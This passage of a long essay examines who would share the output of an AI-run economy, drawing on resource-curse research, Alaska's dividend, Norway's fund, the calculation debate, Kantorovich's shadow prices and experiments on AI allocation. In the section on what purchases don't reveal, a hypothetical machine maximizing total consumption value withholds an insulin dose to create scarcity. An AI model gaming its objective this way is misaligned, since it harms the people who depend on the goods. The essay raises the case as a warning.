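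Drago and Laine also argue that a country that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind its rivals. But small payments would barely slow a country's growth, just as small payments to owners would barely slow a company's, so competition threatens large claims much more than small ones.

### Pensioners and disabled people

Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support old, disabled and destitute people, and they see no law of nature that would prevent such payments from continuing forever. They are responding to the fear that people who can no longer strike will eventually lose their votes and their income.

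People's claims could last even if the taxpayers who fund them were selfish. If one rich person cheated on their taxes, the others would pay for the courts that force the cheat to pay. Each would keep paying because the others would punish anyone who stopped. This works only while everyone expects everyone else to keep paying and punishing. A war or a deal among the richest owners could change those expectations, and the payments could then stop suddenly.

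Pensioners are a weak example of people without bargaining power. They vote in large numbers, many paid into the system for decades, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. People disabled from birth are a better example, because many never paid in and they have too few votes to win an election alone. They mostly receive cash and services, and this support has lasted, which is some evidence that claims of this kind are durable. But the taxpayers who fund it include millions of workers who have disabled relatives or could become disabled themselves. Nobody knows whether a few owners of machines would be as willing to support everyone else.

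### Oil and democracy

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, and political scientists have argued for years about how oil affects them. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data from 1800 to 2006 and compared countries with their own pasts, so that lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Iraq wouldn't distort the result. They found no resource curse. Of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined individually, they judged that at most eight might have suffered from one.

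*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democratisation depended on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, so the first century of the data could show almost nothing about its effect. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries democratised at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, other countries democratised at more than twice the rate of those with at least $100 of oil income per person, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500. Many oil states had become somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

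Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the industry, which let rulers use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. Prichard, Salardi and Segal, in *ICTD Research In Brief 12*, also find support for a political resource curse, using better data on government revenue.

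The evidence on oil's effect on prosperity is more favourable. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes research by Arin and Braunfels that found a robust positive effect of oil revenue on growth, so they called the resource curse "a red herring". But the intelligence curse is about who shares in growth and who has a say, so fast growth wouldn't refute it.

Most of the democracy research is about whether dictatorships become democracies. In countries where people already vote, the more urgent question is whether voting would survive, and the evidence on that is more reassuring. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

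The findings count against a state fund in an undemocratic country, because the trouble began when the income started flowing through the government. Shares that people held directly would avoid that, provided the ruler didn't confiscate them. The findings give much less reason to prefer shares to cash or services in an established democracy.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat then ruled each for decades. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Oman's record contradicts a claim in *Position*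 (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to care for citizens. The paper lists Oman, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia as resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states provide welfare when they fear being overthrown. Oman's rulers faced an organised rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and they used schools and clinics to win over its potential supporters. Oil let them pay for welfare and soldiers at once. Fifteen years after facing a movement that wanted to overthrow their rulers, oil states had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher than oil states that hadn't faced one. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did rebellions in countries without oil.

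Oman's rulers didn't need most people's taxes and educated them anyway. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the intelligence curse but supports the version about leverage. Drago and Laine doubt that revolt could protect people from rulers with advanced AI, who could spot conspirators early and send drones against a crowd. They also think a ruler who gives way under pressure can go back to repression later. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that concessions would last, because cutting an established service gives opponents a cause to unite around.

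The case of Oman favours services, but Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* that direct cash payments to people prevent conflict better than money for local governments does. Sharing a large part of the oil wealth can prevent violence, though sharing only a small part can trigger it. A ruler with an army of machines might not care about either result.

### Why elites extended the vote

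Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich people who controlled governments gave poor people the vote, and with it the power to tax them, because the poor would not have believed a promise of money. The poor could threaten a revolution only at certain moments, and once the danger passed, the rich could stop paying. The vote let the poor set taxes even when there was no threat of revolution. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% by 1927.

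Suppose the six people without machines in the ten-person economy could threaten a revolt in one year out of ten, and the owners would give each of them 3 units in that year to prevent it. Each would average 0.3 units a year. If the six could vote, they could tax the owners and receive 3 units each every year, so they might revolt unless they got the vote. If they could threaten a revolt in nine years out of ten, the owners' payments would average 2.7 units each a year, and the six would have less reason to insist on voting. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

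If machines made revolt impossible, the owners would have no reason to offer either money or votes. People who already had the vote would keep it in this model, but only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take it away. They argue that excluding people is hard once those people have formed parties, but machines that could police a city without human help might make it much easier.

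Historical research gives the theory some support. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each government felt. Governments were more likely to extend the vote when the threat was greater. They also found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights. Machine soldiers would weaken that pressure too.

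But bargaining may explain only a minority of moves to democracy. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every such move since 1800 and concluded that rulers' deliberate choices could account for up to about a third. In the rest, the evidence suggests that rulers tried to prevent democracy but made mistakes. People's labour may therefore have mattered less to their rights than Drago and Laine suppose. Those rights could still be at risk, because a ruler with excellent AI advisers might make fewer mistakes.

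The vote doesn't guarantee anyone a particular income either. Restrepo, Acemoglu, Robinson and the economist Suresh Naidu found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality. Still, if promises last only when people have the power to enforce them, a UBI that someone else can cancel is weaker than a claim that comes with a say in the next decision. That favours voting shares and physical control of machines, which Trammell and Ho also rank above cash for the control they give citizens.

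### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth every year since 1982. Its voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. Politicians may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. The dividend has weaker protection, because its formula is in an ordinary law. In simplified form, the formula is

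dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's income over five years) ÷ (number of recipients).

If the fund earned $3 billion a year and 630,000 people qualified, each would receive $2,500. The payment is based on five years of income, so one bad year on the stock market doesn't wipe it out.

Alaska's first dividend was $1,000. After that, payments ranged from $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015, and people became very attached to them. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the fund's income on the state government. But oil prices fell sharply from 2014, and Alaska had no state income tax or sales tax to make up for the lost revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050.

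| Year | Dividend | Year | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,884 | 2020 | $992 |
| 2015 | $2,072 | 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2017 | $1,100 | 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2018 | $1,600 | 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2019 | $1,606 | 2025 | $1,000 |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 include one-off energy payments of $662 and $298.

One serving and two former state senators sued over the veto, and Alaska's supreme court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the formula alone did not authorize spending, so the legislature had to approve the dividend each year and the governor could veto it. In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state could take from the fund annually, but not how to divide that money between dividends and services. The old formula stayed in the law but has no practical force. In 2025 it would have given each recipient more than $3,500, but they received $1,000,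 which after inflation was worth less than a third of the first dividend.

Alaskans lost this money even though they could vote. A new governor won in 2018 after promising the full dividend, but the legislature wouldn't pay for it. This looks more like an ordinary budget fight than the intelligence curse, since the state spent much of the money on schools, police and other services for the same people. The constitution protected the principal throughout, so a cash payment would probably be safer if its formula were in a constitution too.

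### Norway's spending rule

Norway also saves its oil wealth in a fund, worth over $1.7 trillion by early 2025, but spends the returns on public services instead of sending people cheques. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, on average over time. Politicians first put this return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. Three per cent of $1.7 trillion is $51 billion, or about $9,000 per Norwegian.

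The guideline lets governments spend more in a recession and less in a boom. They spent more than 3% during the pandemic in 2020 and returned to the limit afterwards. Parliament could abandon the guideline at any time, so the law isn't why it has lasted. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable, mostly honest civil service when it found oil. They conclude that few countries could copy it.

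Norway's record supports the case for services, and suggests that a flexible rule can outlast a precise one if politicians want to keep it. But oil provides only about 30% of the state's revenue. Most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, so the government has never had to decide how to treat a population whose work and taxes it did not need.

### Property without useful owners

Shares, like a dividend, depend on other people honouring them. A share belongs to its holder, but it is an entry in a register and has value only while companies and courts act on it. The French nobility had better legal claims than most shareholders and far more influence, yet on the night of 4 August 1789 the National Assembly resolved to abolish their feudal privileges. Three weeks later it declared property "inviolable and sacred", but it no longer counted some of the nobles' old rights as property. The revolutionaries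 cancelled the remaining feudal dues without compensation in 1793, and they also sold the land of nobles who had fled.

Many French nobles who stayed in the country during the Revolution kept much of their land, and in 1825 the restored monarchy compensated families whose land the revolutionaries had sold. The nobles' claims fared better when their allies were in power. People who owned machines but had no power over the government, or over the machines, would be in a similar position to the nobles in 1793.

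Something similar happened more recently to foreign oil companies. According to Andersen and Ross, almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized foreign companies' assets, mostly between the 1960s and the late 1970s. The governments could do this despite the companies' contracts because they controlled the wells. Earlier, the companies could defend their claims because they controlled the shipping and sale of nearly all the world's oil. When Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, the companies boycotted Iranian oil and the country could hardly sell any. By the 1970s, exporters were working together and buyers were short of oil, so a boycott was a much weaker threat.

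A more encouraging example is the shares held by Alaska Natives, which resemble UBC and have lasted for more than half a century. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving them 44 million acres and almost $1 billion through new companies in which they received shares. Powerful oil companies needed a settlement because they wanted a pipeline across land whose ownership was in dispute. Shareholders couldn't sell for the first 20 years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a company's shareholders voted to end it. The governor halved the state dividend in 2016, but he had no power to cut the dividends from these companies. However, people born after the settlement received shares only by gift or inheritance, or if a company chose to issue more.

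These cases suggest that shares are safer than cash while courts work, and that physical control is safer than either when courts fail. In each case, it also helped to own something other people needed, even when it wasn't labour. This is the best argument for Trammell and Ho's stop switches, but the switches would have to cover new machines as well. Suppose the ten people had switches for all 1,000 machines, and a government that controlled the factories built new machines without switches. If the total grew by 10% a year, the machines without switches would outnumber the others after eight years, and the government could then manage even if people turned theirs off.

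### Evidence that could settle the question

Economists could watch what happens as governments come to depend less on taxing wages, and Drago and Laine suggest looking at where states get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies replaced most taxes on work, and established democracies still funded schools for children who would never have jobs, that would be good evidence against the intelligence curse. Ireland is an early case, because corporation tax, much of it from a few American companies, already provides more than a quarter of its tax revenue. But its government still needs Irish workers, so only a much larger shift would be a real test.

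Researchers could also compare groups that employers no longer need but that differ in political power. If governments cut support for migrants who couldn't vote but protected equally unemployable citizens, the right to vote would explain who kept support better than usefulness to employers would. If they cut support for both, Drago and Laine would have a stronger case.

The effect of the type of claim is easier to test before full automation. A country could give people in different regions similar amounts as cash, shares or services, and record which of these politicians cut in the next recession. It could protect some of the cash payments in its constitution, to separate the effect of paying in cash from the effect of weak legal protection.

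Physical force is harder to study in advance, because every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders. The most informative case would be an autocracy that replaced most of its police and soldiers with machines. If its rulers kept paying for clinics and schools once they no longer had to fear revolt or mutiny, Eibl and Hertog's account would need revising, and people elsewhere would have more reason to trust a claim they couldn't enforce.

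## Can a machine find out what people want?

Even if people kept control of the machines and everyone had a secure claim on the output, the machines would still have to learn what to make. In the earlier vote on bread, nine people wanted wheat and the tenth needed rice. Without information about the tenth person's need, the machines would bake one wheat loaf too many. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could learn enough to run a whole economy, and most of their arguments apply to machines as well as to officials.

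### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) argued that a socialist state couldn't work out how to produce things sensibly. He conceded that it could work out which consumer goods to make. If everyone received the same coupons, teetotallers would swap their beer for other people's soft drinks, and the rates at which people swapped would show the state what to make more of. But the state would own every mine and factory, so nobody would buy or sell steel or machine tools, and these would have no prices. Mises thought this would turn long chains of production into "gropings in the dark". To choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine, for example, the state would have to compare options that use different amounts of many things, and without prices it would have no common unit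 for adding them up.

Planners might instead calculate the missing prices. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that a socialist economy could be written as a set of simultaneous equations with the prices as unknowns. Lionel Robbins and others objected that nobody could solve thousands of them. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left over. His 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market* argued that the difficulty was gone because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". Lange admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts of consumer demand against actual sales.

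But Friedrich Hayek had already raised a different problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945): how to get the right numbers into the equations when nobody has them all. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone in a week. Officials who gather statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and so lose details that matter. Prices let people act on this scattered knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine fails, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

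A faster computer doesn't solve that problem, and economists disagree about whether AI does. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to record much of what only local managers used to know. Daron Acemoglu, in a 2023 column in Khaleej Times, took Hayek's argument to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could handle such knowledge. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* argues that the data don't even exist unless people buy and sell the means of production.

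### Knowledge held by machines and by people

The AI company Thinking Machines also agrees with Hayek. It describes productive knowledge as "held privately by those who acquired it through their work", in a passage quoted on an economics blog by DBx (2026). In autonomous production, nobody would acquire knowledge that way. The shipper would be a machine, which could report every half-empty hold instead of reducing the facts to a statistic. Its owner might still keep those facts secret if secrecy were profitable, so this advantage would be greatest where one owner held all the machines or where the law required disclosure.

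Under autonomous production, individuals would still hold the knowledge of what they want. Only a person made ill by wheat knows how ill it makes them, and even they may not know whether they would like a food that nobody has sold yet. Hayek's argument therefore loses much of its force for production but very little for consumption.

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with markets in simulated economies of 150 industries and 140 firms. Each system receives a loss score based on unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms. The planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.31 for an ordinary market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading. Fernández Salguero warns against reading this as evidence for planning, because the design favours the planner. The planner has information about what each industry needs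 from the others, which the firms don't use, and in a typical run 41% of industries have no firm. The planner also starts with an imprecise but usable estimate of what people want, so the simulation doesn't test whether it could find this out, which is the hardest part of the question.

### Kantorovich's shadow prices

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way for a plan to supply the prices that Mises thought it would lack. McAllester applies Kantorovich's result to autonomous production.

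The economy consists of processes, such as baking or steelmaking, that run at rates zₖ. Each has a fixed recipe. At a rate of 1, process k adds an amount aₖᵢ of good i, which is negative if the process uses that good up. Nature supplies an amount eᵢ. What remains of good i for people is

xᵢ = eᵢ + Σₖ zₖ aₖᵢ.

The rates zₖ and remainders xᵢ cannot be negative. People buy some of these goods, each at the price pᵢ at which they buy exactly the amount on offer. Other goods, such as engines that all go into cars, leave no remainder for people to buy, so xᵢ is zero, and McAllester sets pᵢ to zero as well.

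The aim is to maximize consumption weighted by price. A plan is first-order optimal if no small change that the limits allow would add value at current prices, or in symbols, if Σᵢ pᵢ dxᵢ ≤ 0 for every such change. The theorem is that a plan passes this test exactly when each good that consumers don't buy can have a shadow price λᵢ, zero or higher, at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit. The profit of a process at a rate of 1 is

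profitₖ = Σᵢ (pᵢ + λᵢ) aₖᵢ.

It is easy to see why such shadow prices guarantee an optimal plan. Any small change in the plan alters the value of consumption by

Σᵢ pᵢ dxᵢ = Σₖ profitₖ dzₖ − Σᵢ λᵢ dxᵢ.

The first sum can't be positive, because active processes make zero profit and idle ones can only start up, which would break even or lose money. The second sum can't be negative, because the plan uses every engine and the number left over can only rise. Subtracting the second sum therefore can't increase the total, so no small change adds value.

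The proof in the other direction uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best point of a problem with limits like these. They attach a multiplier λᵢ to the limit on each good and μₖ to the limit on each process. No multiplier is negative, and each is zero where its limit isn't binding. At an optimal plan,

μₖ + profitₖ = 0.

An active process runs at a level above zero, its lower limit, so μₖ is zero and so is its profit. For an idle process, μₖ is zero or more, so its profit is zero or less. The multipliers λᵢ are the shadow prices.

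This answers Mises if the planner knows the recipes and can observe what consumers pay. It doesn't answer Hayek, who had accepted in 1945 that even a single mind with all the data would need a numerical value for every scarce resource. The test for an optimal plan is also the same whether a central computer adjusts every process or a separate agent runs each one for profit, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one planner over many.

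### An economy with 12 units of energy

Suppose an economy receives 12 units of energy a day. A loaf takes 1 unit. A car takes 1 unit of energy and 1 unit of steel, and making that steel takes 2 units of energy. People spend 6 a day on bread and 6 on cars.

The best plan makes six loaves and two cars a day, which uses all 12 units of energy (6 × 1 + 2 × (1 + 2)). Loaves sell for 1 and cars for 3. Nobody buys energy or steel, but the plan implies a value for each. Baking breaks even only if energy is worth 1, and steelmaking breaks even only if steel is worth 2. A car then costs 1 + 2 = 3 to make, which is what it sells for. An old furnace needs 3 units of energy to make a unit of steel, so it would lose 1 on each unit and stays idle. Mises thought a planner couldn't compare these two ways of making steel without a market for steel.

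Now suppose income moves from rich people to poor people, who save less and want more bread. Spending on bread rises to 9 and spending on cars falls to 4.8. Six loaves and two cars are still on sale, so the price of a loaf becomes 1.5 and the price of a car becomes 2.4.

| Process | Profit when loaves cost 1 and cars 3 | Profit when loaves cost 1.5 and cars 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Baking a loaf | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 |
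| Making steel | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 3 = 0 |
| Making a car | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 2.4 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.1 |
| Old furnace (idle) | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 |

The plan is no longer optimal, because the 3 units of energy used to make a car worth 2.4 could now make three loaves worth 4.5. Each car therefore loses 2.1. As energy moves to baking, the price of loaves falls and the price of cars rises. If people keep spending 9 on loaves and 4.8 on cars, the plan settles at about 7.8 loaves and 1.4 cars a day, with loaves priced at 1.15 and cars at 3.45.

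Even if production recipes and people's tastes stay the same, the plan depends on who has money. This is why McAllester would trust prices more if everyone had the same basic income.

The total value of consumption can also mislead. In the example, it rose from 12 to 13.8 on the day income moved, although the factories made the same six loaves and two cars. A machine that tracked only this total would report progress whenever people spent more.

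### What purchases don't reveal

A machine could also raise the total by making things scarce. Suppose ten people each need a dose of insulin, which costs 1 when there are ten doses. With only nine, they might bid the price up to 5, and the value of insulin sold would rise from 10 to 45. Under the theorem, every small change is valued at current prices, so withholding a dose counts as a loss of 1. But a machine that simply tried to maximize the total would withhold the dose. McAllester warns in general terms that automated pursuit of this aim might have "alignment vulnerabilities", and creating scarcity is an obvious candidate.

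Demand for new products is harder to discover. A good that nobody has yet offered to consumers has a price of zero in the model, so a plan can pass the test for optimality even if it leaves out something people would love. Lange saw the same weakness in markets, since people wanted television sets only after somebody had created a television industry. He concluded that planners should decide long-term investment as a matter of policy. That would give the machines, or whoever set their aims, a great deal of influence over what people came to want.

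Some wants never show up in purchases. Mises gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a waterfall. The waterworks' accounts might include the lost tourists but not the lost beauty. A machine could ask people how much they value the waterfall, but those who love it have reason to exaggerate.

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out how to make it in people's interest to answer honestly, by charging them for the effect of their answers on everyone else. Suppose saving the waterfall would cost nine of the ten people 2 units between them, and only the tenth wants it saved. If the tenth reports a gain of more than 2, the waterfall survives and the tenth pays 2. Someone who gains 3 does well by telling the truth, while someone who gains only 1 would lose 1 by claiming more than 2. But people with more money can still afford to report larger gains, and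 several people can collude. Voting gives everyone an equal say but ignores how strongly each person feels.

### The redistribution rule that people voted for

DeepMind has tested whether an AI can learn what people will vote for. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. Everyone decided how many coins to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

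The researchers started with three familiar rules. To see how they differ, suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, while three poor players have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| How the rule divides the fund | Rich player | Each poor player |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| By the number of coins each player put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| By the fraction of their own coins each player put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

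The AI looked for a rule that would beat all three. Learning from real people alone would have taken far too many games, so the researchers trained software players to imitate how people had played and voted. The AI then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these imitations. New groups of people played under that rule, and the researchers used their choices to improve the imitations before the next search.

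In the final tests, people played under two rules and then voted on which to use for another round with money at stake. The AI's rule won 66% of votes against equal division, 61% against division by coins and 54.5% against division by fraction. In the most unequal groups, it had no reliable advantage over division by fraction. The AI's rule resembled division by fraction, but paid almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

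The AI needed evidence about real people. Koster and colleagues trained a second version on software players that maximized their own winnings, and 57% of people preferred the original. In unequal groups, the second version paid mainly the three poor players, who were a majority. The rich player then stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The original also won 63% of votes against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

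This is good evidence that a machine can learn which of a few simple rules people prefer. But the voters had tried both rules before choosing, and people can't try two economies for 20 years before choosing one. The winning rule also rewards contributions. In autonomous production, people could contribute savings but not work, so the six people who own no machines would have nothing to contribute.

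### How language models divide things

A language model acting as a machine steward might skip the vote and rely on its own sense of fairness. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four models with people who had solved the same division problems in an earlier study. Suppose one person values objects A, B and C at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. Giving C to the first person and A to the second leaves both with 35 but wastes B. Giving A and C to the first person and B to the second produces 80 and 40, a higher total but a much less equal division. In problems that posed such conflicts, people often chose the most equal outcome, but the models rarely did. Yet two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently chose the equal option when given a list, so they may have had more trouble working out an equal division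 than valuing one.

Those models are old now, but newer ones don't clearly do better. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on questions that 150 people had answered. In a typical question, the reader is one of four pirates and has to say whether it is acceptable to receive a trophy and a jacket worth $73 from a treasure worth $236. Between 55% and 67% of each model's answers matched those of the people it was paired with. Phi-4, a small model, matched best, while the most recent model, GPT-5.6-Terra, reached 61%.

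Part of the gap exists because people disagree, so no single answer can match them all. But the models also differed from people in a consistent way. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, and the models practically never did. When Han and colleagues trained two models on people's answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer. That would be a serious fault in a steward, because the person who needs rice gives an uncommon answer.

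Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave 20 models sole charge of handing out work. The recipients were 12 smaller AI models of varying ability, and the researchers treated each task as a benefit to whoever received it. The score was

(1 − Gini coefficient) × (tasks solved ÷ cost),

so a model had to be both fair and efficient to do well. Most of them favoured the strongest recipients heavily. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple rule that gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. Choosing at random scored 27.6 and beat 15 of the 20 models. The recipients never expressed any wishes, so the experiment measures how models weigh fairness against output, not whether they can find out what anyone wants. Still, a formula would have been a better allocator than any of these models, at least by this score.

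### One shared agent or one agent each

A single planner and a crowd of profit-seeking agents can both reach an optimal plan, according to Kantorovich's theorem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well AI agents do this in practice. In 77 scenarios, it compared one agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, programmers competed to merge their code before a deadline, and urgent patients needed appointments at a full clinic. These are the results for two Claude models, as a share of the best possible outcome.

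| Setting | Opus 5, shared agent | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

If the agents sharing the computing budget couldn't send messages, they managed only 7% and 2%.

The clinic is a small version of Hayek's problem, because the facts that showed how urgent a case was arrived in two to five separate calls. In 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams failed, some agent had all the facts by the end but the patient still didn't get an appointment in time, so missing knowledge usually wasn't what went wrong. In the computing setting, many agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of 16. In a fourth setting, agents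 placed group orders and bookings. Users' special requests nearly always went out to the agent that placed the order, but they were in its view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered.

Simple changes closed much of the gap. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on whatever they heard and book before ending a call. Opus 5's teams then succeeded in 95% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the shared agent. Teams of four and eight also beat the shared agent on the computing budget when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. The results are therefore weak evidence for central planning, and mainly show that agents need clear procedures or someone to set priorities.

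Prices might show which jobs matter most, but the agents in the experiment had none, so an agent with an urgent job couldn't outbid one with a trivial job. The experiment also had no check on whether users described their needs truthfully. Real users who shared a planner would soon learn to call everything urgent. Prices discourage this because a buyer who exaggerates a need has to pay more.

Agents that are copies of one another and see the same evidence can also all make the same choice and get in one another's way. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record of a shared resource and had eight jobs to complete. Groups running a model called Sol finished an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent received a different number, 6 when they received no numbers, and 5.1 when all nine received the same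 number. Gemini also did best with different numbers, though a model called Haiku made the same choice every time. A market made up of copies of one model would lack some of the variety that Hayek thought markets use.

### Experiments that would test both sides

Mises's example of beer drinkers and teetotallers suggests a direct test. Researchers could let a machine choose a month's goods for each of 1,000 households, and give another 1,000 households the same value in cash. The first group could then trade with one another. The machine would have found out what they wanted if they hardly traded and were as satisfied as the households with cash, but not if teetotallers still traded their beer to beer drinkers.

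The machine should run the test once with records of what each household used to buy and once without them. If it did well only with the records, it would still depend on the market it was supposed to replace, and its information would go out of date as people's lives changed. Including households with a new baby or a recent diagnosis would show how quickly that happened.

Researchers could test machines' knowledge of new products by having them forecast the sales of 1,000 products before launch, then comparing the forecasts with those of investors who had risked their own money. If the investors did better, that would support the view that some knowledge appears only when people trade.

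Choosing between one planner and many agents requires a fairer test than any run so far. Fernández Salguero recommends giving planners and firms the same production technology and using data from real economies. Researchers could also repeat the computing-budget experiment with users who earn money when their own jobs finish, which would give them a reason to exaggerate, and let some teams bid for computing time. If the shared agent still did better when users lied to it, the case for a single planner would be much stronger. If the bidding teams did better, an automated economy would probably still need prices that somebody actually pays.
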